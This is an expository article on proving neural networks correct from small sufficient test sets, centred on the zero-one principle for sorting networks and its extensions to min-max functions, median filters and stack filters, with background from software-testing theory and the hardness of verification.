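# Certifying Neural Networks from Tests on Small Restricted Input Sets

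## What does it take to prove something about a network from a few tests?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights are then fixed, and the network maps each input to one output. Certifying a network means proving that its output is correct on every input it may receive. This is difficult because a network usually has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

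For some classes of function, a theorem guarantees that any function that is correct on a small, specially chosen set of inputs is correct on every possible input. The standard example is the zero-one principle, by which a sorting network (a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps) that sorts every string of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers. No such theorem holds for neural networks in general, but some kinds of network satisfy the assumptions of one, and for those, passing a short list of tests can prove that the network is correct.

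### Networks, domains and specifications

Most networks compute in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the results. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes a layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where W_i is the matrix of weights and B_i is the list of added constants. Two ReLU nodes can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Such a network is ordinary software. Urban's lecture slides, *Formal Verification of Machine Learning* (2024), write out a network with two inputs and two hidden layers as a thirteen-line program of weighted sums and "if negative, set to zero".

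Transformers, the networks behind language models, read a sequence of tokens (pieces of words or, in small experiments, integers) and add a step called attention. At each position, attention computes a score s_j for every available position j, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k) that add up to 1. Attention then uses these weights to average vectors that the network computes from the tokens.

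A claim about a network needs a domain, which is the set of inputs the claim covers, and a specification, which states precisely what the network must output on each of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, a task whose specification fits on one line. Katz and colleagues studied prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, which take in distance, angles and speeds and output a score for each of five manoeuvres. One specification requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

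Many tasks have no complete specification. For example, nobody has a formula for which photographs show a cat, so nobody can prove that a network identifies cats correctly. For these tasks, we can only try to prove partial requirements such as stability, which means that small changes to an input don't change its classification.

The domain matters as much as the specification. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks from plain-language descriptions, then certified 12 of 15 on stated domains. One network gives the correct day of the week for every date from 1600 to 2399. Given an input that is not a real date, it still returns a weekday, with no warning.

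### How far exhaustive testing reaches

Testing a network on every input in a small finite domain is a proof, so no theorem is necessary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this for a network that imitates a processor's arithmetic unit. They tested five operations on all pairs of 8-bit numbers, a total of 327,680 inputs, in 4.5 seconds.

A vocabulary of 64 gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences of four tokens. A computer can still test all of these, and Gross and colleagues chose length four because it was the longest for which they could do so. Each further token multiplies the count by 64, so there are more than 10¹⁸ sequences of ten tokens. The count is far larger for images. A 28-by-28 black-and-white image has 784 pixels with two possible values each, which gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images.

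Edsger Dijkstra made the same calculation for hardware in *On the reliability of programs*. A machine at his university multiplied 27-bit numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At 2¹⁴ per second, trying them all would have taken some 30,000 years. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but no foreseeable machine could try more than a tiny fraction of 2⁷⁸⁴ cases.

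With real-valued inputs the domain is infinite, so testing every input is impossible even in principle. Before the work of Katz and colleagues, engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such testing cannot show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour. On a computer the domain is finite, because the computer stores each input in finitely many bits, but five 32-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, which is still far too many to test.

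### Why passing tests proves nothing by itself

Suppose a network f with one real input passes every test on some finite list. Add to it the function

b(x) = ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − h) + ReLU(x − a − 2h).

The function b is a triangular bump of width 2h and height h. All three terms are zero below a. Only the first term is active between a and a + h, so b rises with slope 1 to the height h. The second term becomes active at a + h and changes the slope to 1 − 2 = −1, so b returns to zero at a + 2h. The third term then becomes active and makes the slopes cancel, so b stays at zero.

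We can choose a and h so that the bump fits between two neighbouring test points. The network f + b then gives the same output as f on every test, but if f is right between those points, f + b is wrong there. Multiplying the bump by a million makes the error a million times larger without changing any test result. Adding tests narrows the gaps but never closes them. The same construction works for networks with many inputs if we replace x with a weighted sum of the inputs. Finitely many tests give finitely many values of that sum, so the bump can go in a gap between them.

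On a finite domain, an even smaller change can make a correct network wrong. Let p be any of the 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures, and let m be its number of black pixels. For a picture x, let a be the number of black pixels it shares with p and b the number it has elsewhere. A single ReLU node can compute ReLU(a − b − (m − 1)). This equals 1 when x = p, and because each pixel where x differs from p lowers a − b by one, it equals 0 for every other picture. Adding this node to a correct network makes it wrong on p and nowhere else. Tests can therefore prove an arbitrary ReLU network correct on this domain only if they cover all 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures. Random testing doesn't avoid the problem, because a uniformly random picture exposes the fault with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴.

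Trained networks rarely contain a fault this contrived, but the construction shows that passing the tests isn't enough to prove a network correct everywhere. The proof also needs a justification from outside the test results.

### Assumption, test set, conclusion

Proving something about a network from a few tests requires an assumption that restricts the function to a class without hidden bumps that the tests could miss. Every result of this kind combines an assumption about the function, a test set, and a property that then holds on the whole domain. For a given class and specification, a test set is sufficient if every network in the class that passes on it meets the specification everywhere.

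Linear maps give the smallest example. A map f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c f(x) for all inputs x and y and all numbers c. Let e_i be the unit vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Any input with entries x₁, …, x_n is the sum x₁e₁ + … + x_n e_n, and linearity gives

f(x) = x₁ f(e₁) + … + x_n f(e_n).

The n values on the right determine f completely. If the specification is a particular linear map, n tests, one per unit vector, prove that f meets it on all inputs. For the 784-pixel picture, that means 784 tests instead of 2⁷⁸⁴. An affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant, needs one more test, at the zero vector.

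Without the assumption, a network can pass the same tests and still be wrong, because the tests suffice only for networks in the assumed class. For example, a ReLU network outside that class can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If the specification is the sum x₁ + x₂, the network matches it on all three tests, giving 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 on (0, 0). But on (1, 1) the network returns 1, while the correct output is 2.

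Linearity is too strong for most networks worth having. Two weaker assumptions do more of the work:

- A function is monotone if raising any input never lowers the output. The function x₁ + 2x₂ is monotone and x₁ − x₂ is not.
- A function commutes with a transformation if transforming the input first gives the same result as transforming the output afterwards. Tripling commutes with doubling, since 3(2x) = 2(3x). Adding one does not, since 2x + 1 differs from 2(x + 1).

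The maximum of two numbers is not linear, but it commutes with every monotone function t of one number, because max(t(x₁), t(x₂)) = t(max(x₁, x₂)).

### What software testing already knew

Decades ago, computer scientists worked out the general logic of proving something from a few tests, for ordinary programs. Dijkstra's famous remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence was about mechanisms that the tester treats as a black box. In a less famous continuation, he recommended studying the mechanism's internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". Those cases form a sufficient test set, though he did not use that term.

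Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that a successful test shows a program is correct if the criterion, the rule that decides which sets of inputs count as an adequate test, meets two conditions. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, states these conditions in logical form. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes all the test sets that satisfy it or fails all of them. It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, the program fails at least one test set that satisfies the criterion. When both conditions hold, passing one such test set proves the program correct. If the program passed one and were still wrong on some input, then by validity it would fail another, which contradicts reliability.

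The bump example shows that either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose the specification is "output 0 everywhere between 0 and 1", but the network computes a bump in the middle. The criterion "test exactly the points 0 and 1" is reliable, because only one test set satisfies it, but it is not valid, because those points miss the bump. The criterion "test any two points" is valid but not reliable, because some pairs hit the bump and others miss it.

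According to Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both of the theorem's conditions. Weyuker and Ostrand observed in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion meets at least one of them. If a criterion is not valid for a program, the program is wrong but passes every adequate test set, so the test sets all agree, as the other condition requires. Research then moved from ideal criteria to practical approximations, such as requiring the tests to execute every statement of the program.

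Howden's result rules out a recipe that works for all programs, but not one that works for a restricted class. Bougé's version of the theory judges a test against a restricted class of possible programs, which the tester describes in advance through hypotheses. A fixed test set is automatically reliable, so only its validity needs to be established, and validity across the whole class is the same as sufficiency.

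Marie-Claude Gaudel built a working method on this idea in *Testing can be formal, too* (1995). The method starts from the exhaustive test set, which contains every instance of every axiom in the specification and is generally infinite. Under a minimal hypothesis (roughly, that the program behaves as a mathematical function, with no hidden memory), a program passes the whole set if and only if it is correct. The tester then adds hypotheses to reduce the number of tests needed. A uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that if the program is right on one input from some region, it is right on the whole region. A regularity hypothesis is the assumption that if the program is right on all inputs up to a certain size, it is right at every size. Gaudel treats hypotheses and tests as a pair (H, T), and calls the pair valid if, given H, passing T implies passing the exhaustive set.

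Weaker hypotheses require larger test sets. The minimal hypothesis requires the full exhaustive set. The hypothesis that the program is correct requires no tests at all, which makes the proof valid but useless. When a proof uses very few tests, its conclusion may likewise come entirely from the hypothesis.

Gaudel describes an experiment in which the hypotheses were not proved. Researchers made 1,345 altered copies of a small program from a nuclear safety shutdown system. Five sets of 282 tests, all chosen under the same hypotheses, each rejected between 96.5 and 97.8 per cent of the copies. That is a good score for black-box testing, and some of the alterations may have been harmless. But the hypotheses were false for any faulty copy that passed, and its test results did not reveal this.

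### Three ways to obtain the assumption

A neural network's entire function is specified by its weights and a few simple operations. This may make it possible to prove hypotheses that testers of most other software could only assume.

One way to guarantee the assumption is to choose an architecture that satisfies it whatever weights training produces. For example, a network with no activation functions is affine, and a ReLU network with no negative weights is monotone. However, such an architecture excludes functions one might have wanted.

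Another approach is to train the network freely and then prove that the result satisfies the assumption. One of Urban's examples is small enough to follow by hand. The inputs x and y range between 0 and 1. The first hidden layer computes u = x + y + 4, which lies between 4 and 6, and v = 0.5x + 0.5y + 3, which lies between 3 and 4. The second computes 2u + 3v, which lies between 17 and 24, and u − v, which lies between 0 and 3. None of these can be negative, so every ReLU returns its argument unchanged and the network is affine on the whole input square.

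The network has two outputs, p = (2u + 3v) − (u − v) − 14 and q = 0.5(2u + 3v) − 1.5(u − v) − 8, and the specification is that p exceeds q throughout the square. Intervals alone can't prove this, because they put p between 0 and 10 and q between −4 and 4, which overlap. Urban uses a more precise analysis, but four tests would also be enough. The difference p − q is affine, and an affine function on a square takes its smallest value at a corner. At the corners the difference is 3, 5, 5 and 7, so p exceeds q at every point in the square. The intervals are still precise enough to prove the assumption.

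Networks of realistic size are rarely this easy to certify, because many of their ReLUs switch on and off within the domain, making the map only piecewise affine. Katz and colleagues note that some earlier verification methods avoided this problem by considering only input regions so small that no ReLU changes state.

The remaining way is to sample. To test linearity, one can draw random pairs of inputs and check whether f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). A thousand independent passes show, with 95 per cent confidence, that random pairs violate the equation less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. This is statistical evidence for linearity, not a proof, so a certificate that relies on it has an unproved premise, however rigorous its other steps are. Sampling inputs can also be the wrong method. *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, a theoretical paper from 2025, studies property testers, which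 are randomised procedures that accept objects with a property and reject, with high probability, objects far from having it. In one of its examples, a tester that reads a sample of a network's weights detects that the network does not compute the constant 0, while evaluating the network on uniformly random inputs fails badly.

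## Why are zeros and ones enough to test a sorting network?

A sorting network only takes minimums and maximums, which commute with every non-decreasing function. This property makes a small test set sufficient, and the design guarantees it, so nobody has to prove it for each network separately. Engineers and mathematicians have studied sorting networks since about 1954, first as hardware.

### Comparators on wires

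A comparator network has n horizontal wires, numbered from top to bottom. Each wire carries one number from left to right. A comparator (i, j) joins wire i to a lower wire j, putting the smaller of their two numbers on wire i and the larger on wire j. The sequence of comparators is the same for every input. A sorting network is a comparator network that outputs the numbers in non-decreasing order from top to bottom for every input.

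*Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (Bundala, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with four wires and five comparators. The first layer has comparators (1, 2) and (3, 4), the second has (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the third has (2, 3). Comparators in the same layer share no wires, so they can work at the same time. The depth of a network is its number of layers, which is three here.

Suppose the numbers 9, 5, 2, 6 enter. The first layer turns them into 5, 9, 2, 6, the second into 2, 6, 5, 9, and the third into 2, 5, 6, 9. The network also sorts any other input, because after the first layer the smallest number is on wire 1 or 3 and the largest is on wire 2 or 4. The second layer moves them to wires 1 and 4, and the third puts the middle two in order.

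Many familiar sorting programs don't perform a fixed sequence of comparisons. Rajasekaran and Sen (2005) note in *A generalization of the 0–1 principle for sorting* that bubblesort does, but mergesort, quicksort and heapsort do not.

### The zero-one principle and its proof

By the zero-one principle, a comparator network with n wires sorts every list of n numbers if and only if it sorts all 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. A network that sorts every list must sort these strings, since zeros and ones are numbers. Proving the converse takes three steps.

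Start with a single comparator and a non-decreasing function t. We have already seen that the maximum commutes with t. So does the minimum: if x ≤ y, then t(x) ≤ t(y), and therefore

min(t(x), t(y)) = t(x) = t(min(x, y)).

If x > y, the same argument works with x and y exchanged. So both outputs of a comparator commute with t.

Next, we run the whole network twice, once on a list a and once on t(a), which is a with t applied to each entry. At the start, every wire in the second run carries t of what it carries in the first. By the first step, each comparator preserves this relation, so it holds at the end too, and C(t(a)) = t(C(a)), where C(a) is the output on a. The textbook chapter *Sorting Networks* illustrates this with the function that halves a number and rounds up. It turns 9, 5, 2, 6 into 5, 3, 1, 3, which the four-wire network sorts to 1, 3, 3, 5. Applying the function to the earlier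 output 2, 5, 6, 9 gives the same list.

Finally, suppose the network fails to sort some list a. Then its output has a number u above a smaller number v. Let t be the threshold function that sends numbers below u to 0 and all others to 1, so t(u) = 1 and t(v) = 0. By the second step, the network's output on the binary string t(a) has a 1 above a 0. So a network that fails on some list also fails on some binary string, which means that a network that sorts every binary string sorts every list.

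The principle was already a textbook result when Smith (1972) wrote the MIT thesis *An Analysis of Sorting Networks*, which cites Donald Knuth for the proof. Smith also proves a variation of an older theorem by Bouricius that applies to more than thresholds. Suppose two input lists have the same order, except that unequal entries in the first may be equal in the second. Then the network's two outputs are related in the same way.

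The proof uses only the fact that comparators commute with t, and some other kinds of functions do too. Without this property, the conclusion fails. For example, a program that counts the zeros in its input, then prints that many zeros and a one for every other entry, passes all 2ⁿ tests, but given 9, 5, 2, 6, it prints four ones.

### From a missorted list to a failing string

The four-wire network with the comparators (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (2, 3), (1, 2), in that order, has as many comparators as the correct network above, but it doesn't sort every input. The first comparator leaves the smaller of the numbers on wires 1 and 2 on wire 1. The next three sort wires 2 to 4. The last must insert the number on wire 1 into that sorted list, but can move it down only one place.

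The network therefore fails when the number on wire 1 has to move further, as it does for 9, 7, 2, 4. The output is 2, 7, 4, 9, with 7 above 4. A threshold with cut-off 7 turns the input into 1, 1, 0, 0, and the two runs then proceed in parallel:

| After comparator | Numbers | Zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|
| (input) | 9, 7, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 2) | 7, 9, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| (2, 3) | 7, 2, 9, 4 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
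| (3, 4) | 7, 2, 4, 9 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| (2, 3) | 7, 2, 4, 9 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| (1, 2) | 2, 7, 4, 9 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

In every row, the right-hand entry is the thresholded version of the middle one. This network fails on only one of the 16 binary strings, 1100. It fails on four of the 24 orderings of four different numbers, the ones where the two largest numbers enter on the top two wires.

### How many tests, and which ones

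A network with 16 wires can receive 16 different numbers in 16! orders, or about 2.1 × 10¹³, but it can receive only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 binary strings. A computer can try all of those strings in well under a second.

Strings that are already in order don't need to be tested, because a comparator only swaps values that are out of order. There are n + 1 such strings, one for each possible number of ones, which leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 tests. That is 11 tests for four wires and 65,519 for sixteen.

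We can't drop any of the others, because for every unsorted string there is a network that fails on that string and no other. Parberry (1991), in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification*, gives a recipe for the string of k ones followed by n − k zeros, and the faulty network above is the case n = 4, k = 2:

1. Move the minimum of the first k wires to wire 1.
2. Sort the other n − 1 wires.
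3. Insert the value on wire 1 into the sorted list, but let it pass at most n − k − 1 places.

If any of the first k inputs is 0, wire 1 carries a 0 after the first step, and that 0 is already in the right place. If all k are ones and there is another 1 further down, at most n − k − 1 zeros remain, and the insertion moves the 1 on wire 1 past all of them. Only the chosen string has n − k zeros for that 1 to pass, so the insertion stops one place too early. Rearranging the wires gives the networks for the other unsorted strings.

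Fonollosa (2018), in *SAT encodings for sorting networks, single-exception sorting networks and ε-halvers*, searched by computer for the smallest such networks on up to ten wires. They need five comparators on four wires and twelve on six, the same numbers as the smallest correct sorting networks. Adding one comparator always repairs the fault.

Published counts of the tests needed differ because the definitions differ. Smith lets comparators point either way and lets the network sort into any fixed order of the wires. Under that definition, every string except the two constant ones is needed, which makes 2ⁿ − 2 tests. Rajasekaran and Sen remark that no proper subset of the 2ⁿ strings is enough. Taken literally, this is wrong, because every comparator network sorts the constant strings correctly.

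A test set can be smaller if it may include numbers other than zeros and ones. A list of n different numbers has one threshold string for each possible number of ones, and a network sorts the list exactly when it sorts all those strings. An exercise in *Sorting Networks* covers the descending list n, n − 1, …, 1, which a network sorts exactly when it sorts the n − 1 strings 10…0, 110…0 and so on up to 1…10.

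This lets us calculate the minimum number of lists. Let C(n, k) be the number of strings of length n with k ones, and let h be n/2, rounded down. One of the C(n, h) strings with h ones is already sorted. Each of the others needs its own list, because some network fails to sort only that string, and each list has only one threshold string with h ones. So we need at least C(n, h) − 1 lists.

That many lists are also enough. A standard theorem of combinatorics lets us divide all 2ⁿ strings into C(n, h) chains, where each string in a chain comes from the one before by changing a single 0 to a 1. One chain runs from the all-zeros string to the all-ones string. We can number the wires so that this chain consists of the sorted strings, which need no test. Each other chain needs only one list, whose thresholds include every string in the chain.

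For four wires the minimum is five lists, for example 4321, 3142, 2413, 4123 and 1432. The faulty network above sorts all of these except 4321. For sixteen wires the minimum is 12,869 lists, about a fifth of the number of binary strings needed.

Random testing is much weaker. The 16-wire network that fails only on eight ones followed by eight zeros missorts an ordering only if the eight largest numbers enter on the top eight wires, which happens once in 12,870 orderings. A test of a thousand random orderings would miss the fault more than nine times in ten.

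### Verification is hard in general

Even the smallest test set grows exponentially with the number of wires, and at 64 wires there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ binary strings. Chung and Ravikumar proved in 1989 that deciding whether a comparator network sorts is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Checking that a given string fails is quick, but no known method quickly confirms correctness in every case, even by examining how the comparators are arranged instead of running tests.

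Parberry's version of the proof starts from a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and n clauses of three variables each. Every variable occurs exactly three times, and a solution must make exactly one variable in each clause true. The proof gives a fast way to turn the puzzle into a comparator network with five wires per variable, three of which carry the variable's value to the clauses where it occurs. Each clause is a three-wire sorter, which outputs 0, 0, 1 if and only if exactly one of its variables is true. The last component sorts every string except those that encode a solution. The whole network is therefore a sorting network exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to verify sorting networks would also be a fast way to decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

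Parberry (1990), in *Single-exception sorting networks and the computational complexity of optimal sorting network verification*, showed that verifying a sorting network stays co-NP-complete even when the network is only a little over twice as deep as necessary. The depth matters because nobody would build a needlessly deep network. The 1991 paper reduced the depth to about 4 log₂ n layers more than the minimum. Parberry conjectured that verification is hard even at the minimum depth.

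These results concern the worst case. A network with a regular structure can still have a short proof of correctness, and the zero-one principle helps to find it. *Sorting Networks* (Har-Peled, 2021) describes a network that sorts any binary string with a single block of ones or a single block of zeros, when the length n is a power of two. The first layer compares each wire i in the top half with wire i + n/2. Checking the possible positions of the block shows that one half then contains only equal values, the other half again has a single block, and no value in the top half exceeds any in the bottom half. Repeating this within each half sorts the string in log₂ n layers.

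A sorted binary string followed by a second one in reverse order forms a string of this kind. The same layers can therefore merge two sorted halves, and repeated merging sorts the whole input. For 16 wires, the design has 80 comparators in ten layers. The argument holds whenever the number of wires is a power of two, so the 65,519 tests for 16 wires are unnecessary.

### Networks that sort almost every string

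A network that sorts most binary strings does not necessarily sort most lists. For example, adding an upside-down comparator to the end of a correct 16-wire sorting network can put the larger of the values on the bottom two wires on wire 15 instead of wire 16. Those two values are equal unless the input contains exactly one 1, which then ends up on wire 15. The altered network therefore fails on only 16 of the 65,536 binary strings, or 0.02 per cent, but it sorts no list of 16 different numbers, because it always puts the largest on wire 15.

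Rajasekaran and Sen avoid this problem by considering each number of ones separately. They prove that if a network sorts at least a fraction α of the strings with each possible number of ones, it sorts at least a fraction 1 − (1 − α)n of all orderings. For a fixed k, each string with k ones is a threshold of the same number of orderings. So if the network fails on at most a fraction 1 − α of those strings, at most the same fraction of orderings has a failing threshold with k ones. Summing over the possible values of k shows that at most a fraction (1 − α)n of orderings has any failing threshold.

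For n = 16 and α = 0.99, the network sorts at least 84 per cent of all orderings. The network always sorts the two constant strings, so only 15 values of k matter, and the bound improves to 85 per cent. The theorem gives no information once α falls to 1 − 1/n, which is 93.75 per cent for 16 wires.

The bound can also be much lower than the true fraction of orderings sorted. The faulty four-wire network sorts every string except one of the six with two ones, so α = 5/6 and the theorem guarantees only a third of the orderings. The network actually sorts 20 of 24. Rajasekaran and Sen leave open whether the factor n is necessary, but they show that the fraction of missorted orderings is at least the largest fraction of failing strings for any single k. In the four-wire example, both fractions are 1/6.

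If α comes from a random sample of strings, the conclusion is only a statistical estimate, as with sampled tests of linearity.

### Machine-checked proofs about the best networks

Researchers also use the principle to prove that no smaller or shallower network can sort. Bundala and colleagues settled the minimum depth for 11 to 16 wires. For 11 wires, they had to rule out every seven-layer network, of which there are more than 10³¹. They used symmetry to reduce the possible first two layers to 28 cases. They then wrote the rest of the problem as logical formulas, and a standard solver showed that the formulas have no solution. Restricting the inputs to zeros and ones makes these formulas easy to write, because the minimum of two bits is their "and" and the maximum is their "or".

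Such impossibility proofs use only the obvious half of the zero-one principle, which is that if no seven-layer network sorts all binary strings, then none sorts all lists. The other half shows that testing other numbers would not rule out any more networks, since any network that sorts all binary strings also sorts every list.

These searches are so large that a programming error could easily go unnoticed. The search that proved 25 comparators are the minimum for nine wires took more than ten years of processor time. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015), in *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks*, therefore formalised the theory in the proof assistant Coq and extracted from it a checking program that is correct by construction. The checker reads a log of the search and ignores any wrong entries, so its result doesn't depend on the search program being correct. They used it to confirm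 the results for up to eight wires in that paper, and later confirmed the result for nine. They formally define a sorting network using only binary strings.

Harder (2020), in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, also separated the search from the checking to prove that 11 wires need 35 comparators and 12 wires need 39. A multithreaded search produced a certificate, a long derivation in which every step follows one of four simple rules. A small program, proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, checked the derivation for 11 wires. The result for 12 wires follows from the result for 11 by a known inequality.

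### Components that sort more than two numbers

Some designs replace comparators with larger components that sort k numbers at once. *Towards Simpler Sorting Networks and Monotone Circuits for Majority* (2023) applies the zero-one principle unchanged to such networks. The principle still holds because each component sorts correctly by definition, and sorting commutes with every non-decreasing function.

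The principle cannot establish that the component itself works. Kent and Pattichis (2023), in *Beyond 0-1*, point out that zeros and ones can put two inputs in every possible order but not three, because a binary string never contains three different values. A faulty 3-sorter could sort all eight binary inputs correctly and still put 1, 2, 3 in the wrong order. For these components they propose the 1-N principle: testing an N-sorter on all distinct orderings of N values is necessary and sufficient to prove it correct. This assumes that the component responds only to the order of its inputs, not their size. Otherwise it could fail only on large numbers, and no finite list of tests would be enough.

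Kent and Pattichis construct much smaller test sets for complete networks built from their own N-sorters. With 12 inputs, these sets contain less than a millionth of the 12! orderings, or fewer than 480 lists. Testing an arbitrary comparator network on 12 wires requires at least C(12, 6) − 1 = 923 lists, so the smaller sets can be sufficient only because of the structure of those particular designs.

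## Which neural networks commute with something useful?

The zero-one principle extends to any neural network that commutes with every non-decreasing function, because the principle's proof uses only this property of comparators. But such a network can compute very few functions.

### What commutation implies

Let f be a function that takes n numbers and returns one, such as a single output of a network. Suppose that

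f(t(x₁), …, t(x_n)) = t(f(x₁, …, x_n))

for every input and every non-decreasing function t.

Then the output of f is always one of its inputs. Suppose f returned 4 on the input 9, 5, 2. Let t round every number down to the nearest of 2, 5 and 9, and send numbers below 2 to 2. This t leaves all three inputs unchanged, so f must still return 4. But f commutes with t, so it must also return t(4) = 2, which is a contradiction. The same construction rules out any other output that is not among the inputs. In particular, f returns 0 or 1 on every binary string.

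The values of f on binary strings also determine all its other values. Let t_c be the threshold function with cut-off c. By commutation, f(x) is at least c exactly when f returns 1 on t_c(x). Since f(x) is one of the inputs, f(x) is the largest input c for which f returns 1 on t_c(x). For example, if x = (9, 5, 2), the cut-offs 2, 5 and 9 give the strings 111, 110 and 100. If f returns 1 on 110 and 0 on 100, then f(9, 5, 2) = 5.

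Finally, f is monotone on binary strings. Let p and q be binary strings such that q has a 1 wherever p does. Adding them position by position gives a list x of 0s, 1s and 2s. The cut-off 2 turns x into p, and the cut-off 1 turns it into q. If f(p) = 1, then f(x) is at least 2, and therefore at least 1, so f(q) = 1.

These facts give a formula for f. Call a set S of positions winning if f returns 1 on the string with ones at exactly those positions. By monotonicity, f(x) is at least c exactly when all the inputs in some winning set are at least c. So

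f(x) = max over winning sets S of (min of x_i for i in S),

which is a min-max function. Conversely, every min-max function commutes with every non-decreasing function, because the minimum and the maximum do. For the median of three numbers, the winning sets are those with at least two positions, and the formula becomes max(min(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₃), min(x₂, x₃)).

If the specification is a min-max function, the binary strings are a sufficient test set. The two constant strings need no test, because f can only return the value they contain, so 2ⁿ − 2 strings remain. If the specification is anything else, no network in the class can meet it. The class contains only 4 functions of two inputs, 18 of three and 166 of four. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) note in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* that Richard Dedekind posed the problem of counting them for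 general n in 1897, and that the count still has no concise formula.

If the order of the inputs doesn't matter either, f must be an order statistic, meaning it returns the k-th smallest input for some fixed k. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) states this result. A single test on the list 1, 2, …, n then identifies f, because the output is k.

### Median filters

Signal engineers arrived at the same class of functions in the 1980s through the median filter, which replaces each sample of a signal or pixel of an image with the median of the values in a small window around it. It removes isolated spikes without blurring edges the way averaging does.

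In *Median filtering by threshold decomposition* (1984), Fitch, Coyle and Gallagher studied the effect of applying a median filter repeatedly until the signal stops changing. They showed that one can instead split the signal into binary signals and filter each of those. In *Threshold decomposition of multidimensional ranked order operations* (1985), they extended the result to all filters based on the rank order of the values in the window.

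The decomposition uses one cut-off for each level. If x is a whole number between 0 and m, exactly x of the cut-offs 1, …, m are at or below it, so x = t₁(x) + … + t_m(x). Marcondes, Alves and Hashimoto (2026), in *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters*, illustrate this with a filter that returns the second-smallest value in a window. The window contains 6, 3, 7, 5, 5, and m is 8:

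| Cut-off | Window after thresholding | Second smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight cut-offs give a 1, which matches the second-smallest value, 5. As the cut-off rises, the output changes from 1 to 0 and never changes back, because the filter is monotone on binary windows. Wendt, Coyle and Gallagher (1986), in *Stack filters*, called this the stacking property.

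A stack filter is any filter with a finite window that commutes with thresholding. Maragos and Schafer proved in *Morphological Filters-Part II* (1987) that these are exactly the filters one can build from finitely many minimums and maximums. To design one, an engineer can choose a logical formula without "not", then replace "and" with the minimum and "or" with the maximum. *Computing the output distribution and selection probabilities of a stack filter* (2010) applies this to "((b or c) and a) or b". For a = 3, b = 2 and c = 4, the filter returns max(min(max(2, 4), 3), 2) = 3.

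Testing only binary inputs greatly reduces the number of tests. A 3-by-3 window in an image with 256 grey levels has 256⁹ possible contents, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, but only 512 of them are binary.

Binary inputs can determine a filter even if it doesn't commute with thresholds. *On the representation of stack operators by mathematical morphology* (Marcondes, 2025) drops the monotonicity requirement, so a filter can apply any Boolean function to each thresholded window and add the results. For example, the function can be an edge detector that returns 0 if all the pixels in a binary window are equal and 1 otherwise. On a grey window, the sum is the number of thresholds that separate the darkest pixel from the brightest, so the filter computes the maximum minus the minimum. For a window containing only 3 and 5, this is 2, which is not one of the inputs. The binary windows are still a sufficient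 test set for such filters, provided one has proved that the filter equals the sum.

### Functions that depend only on order

Marichal and Mesiar arrive at min-max functions through the theory of measurement. Suppose several judges grade each object on a scale where only the order of the grades has meaning. Relabelling the grades can then change which object has the higher average, even if it preserves their order. For example, the grades 3 and 5 have a lower average than 1 and 8, but if we relabel 3 as 4 and 5 as 7, the first average becomes 5.5 and the second stays at 4.5. A function that respects the scale must commute with every order-preserving relabelling, that is, every strictly increasing function that maps the scale onto itself.

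This condition is weaker than commuting with every non-decreasing function, because it leaves out functions such as thresholds, which can make two different numbers equal. For example, the mode, which returns the most frequent input and the smallest one in a tie, commutes with every strictly increasing function. On three binary inputs it agrees with the median, so it passes all eight binary tests for the median, even though on 1, 2, 3 the mode is 1 and the median is 2.

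Marichal and Mesiar describe all functions that satisfy the weaker condition on an open interval. For each ordering of the inputs, including ties, such a function always returns the input in one particular position. So a sufficient test set needs one list for each ordering, or 13 lists for three inputs and 75 for four. Binary strings suffice again if the function is also monotone or continuous, since either property makes it a min-max function.

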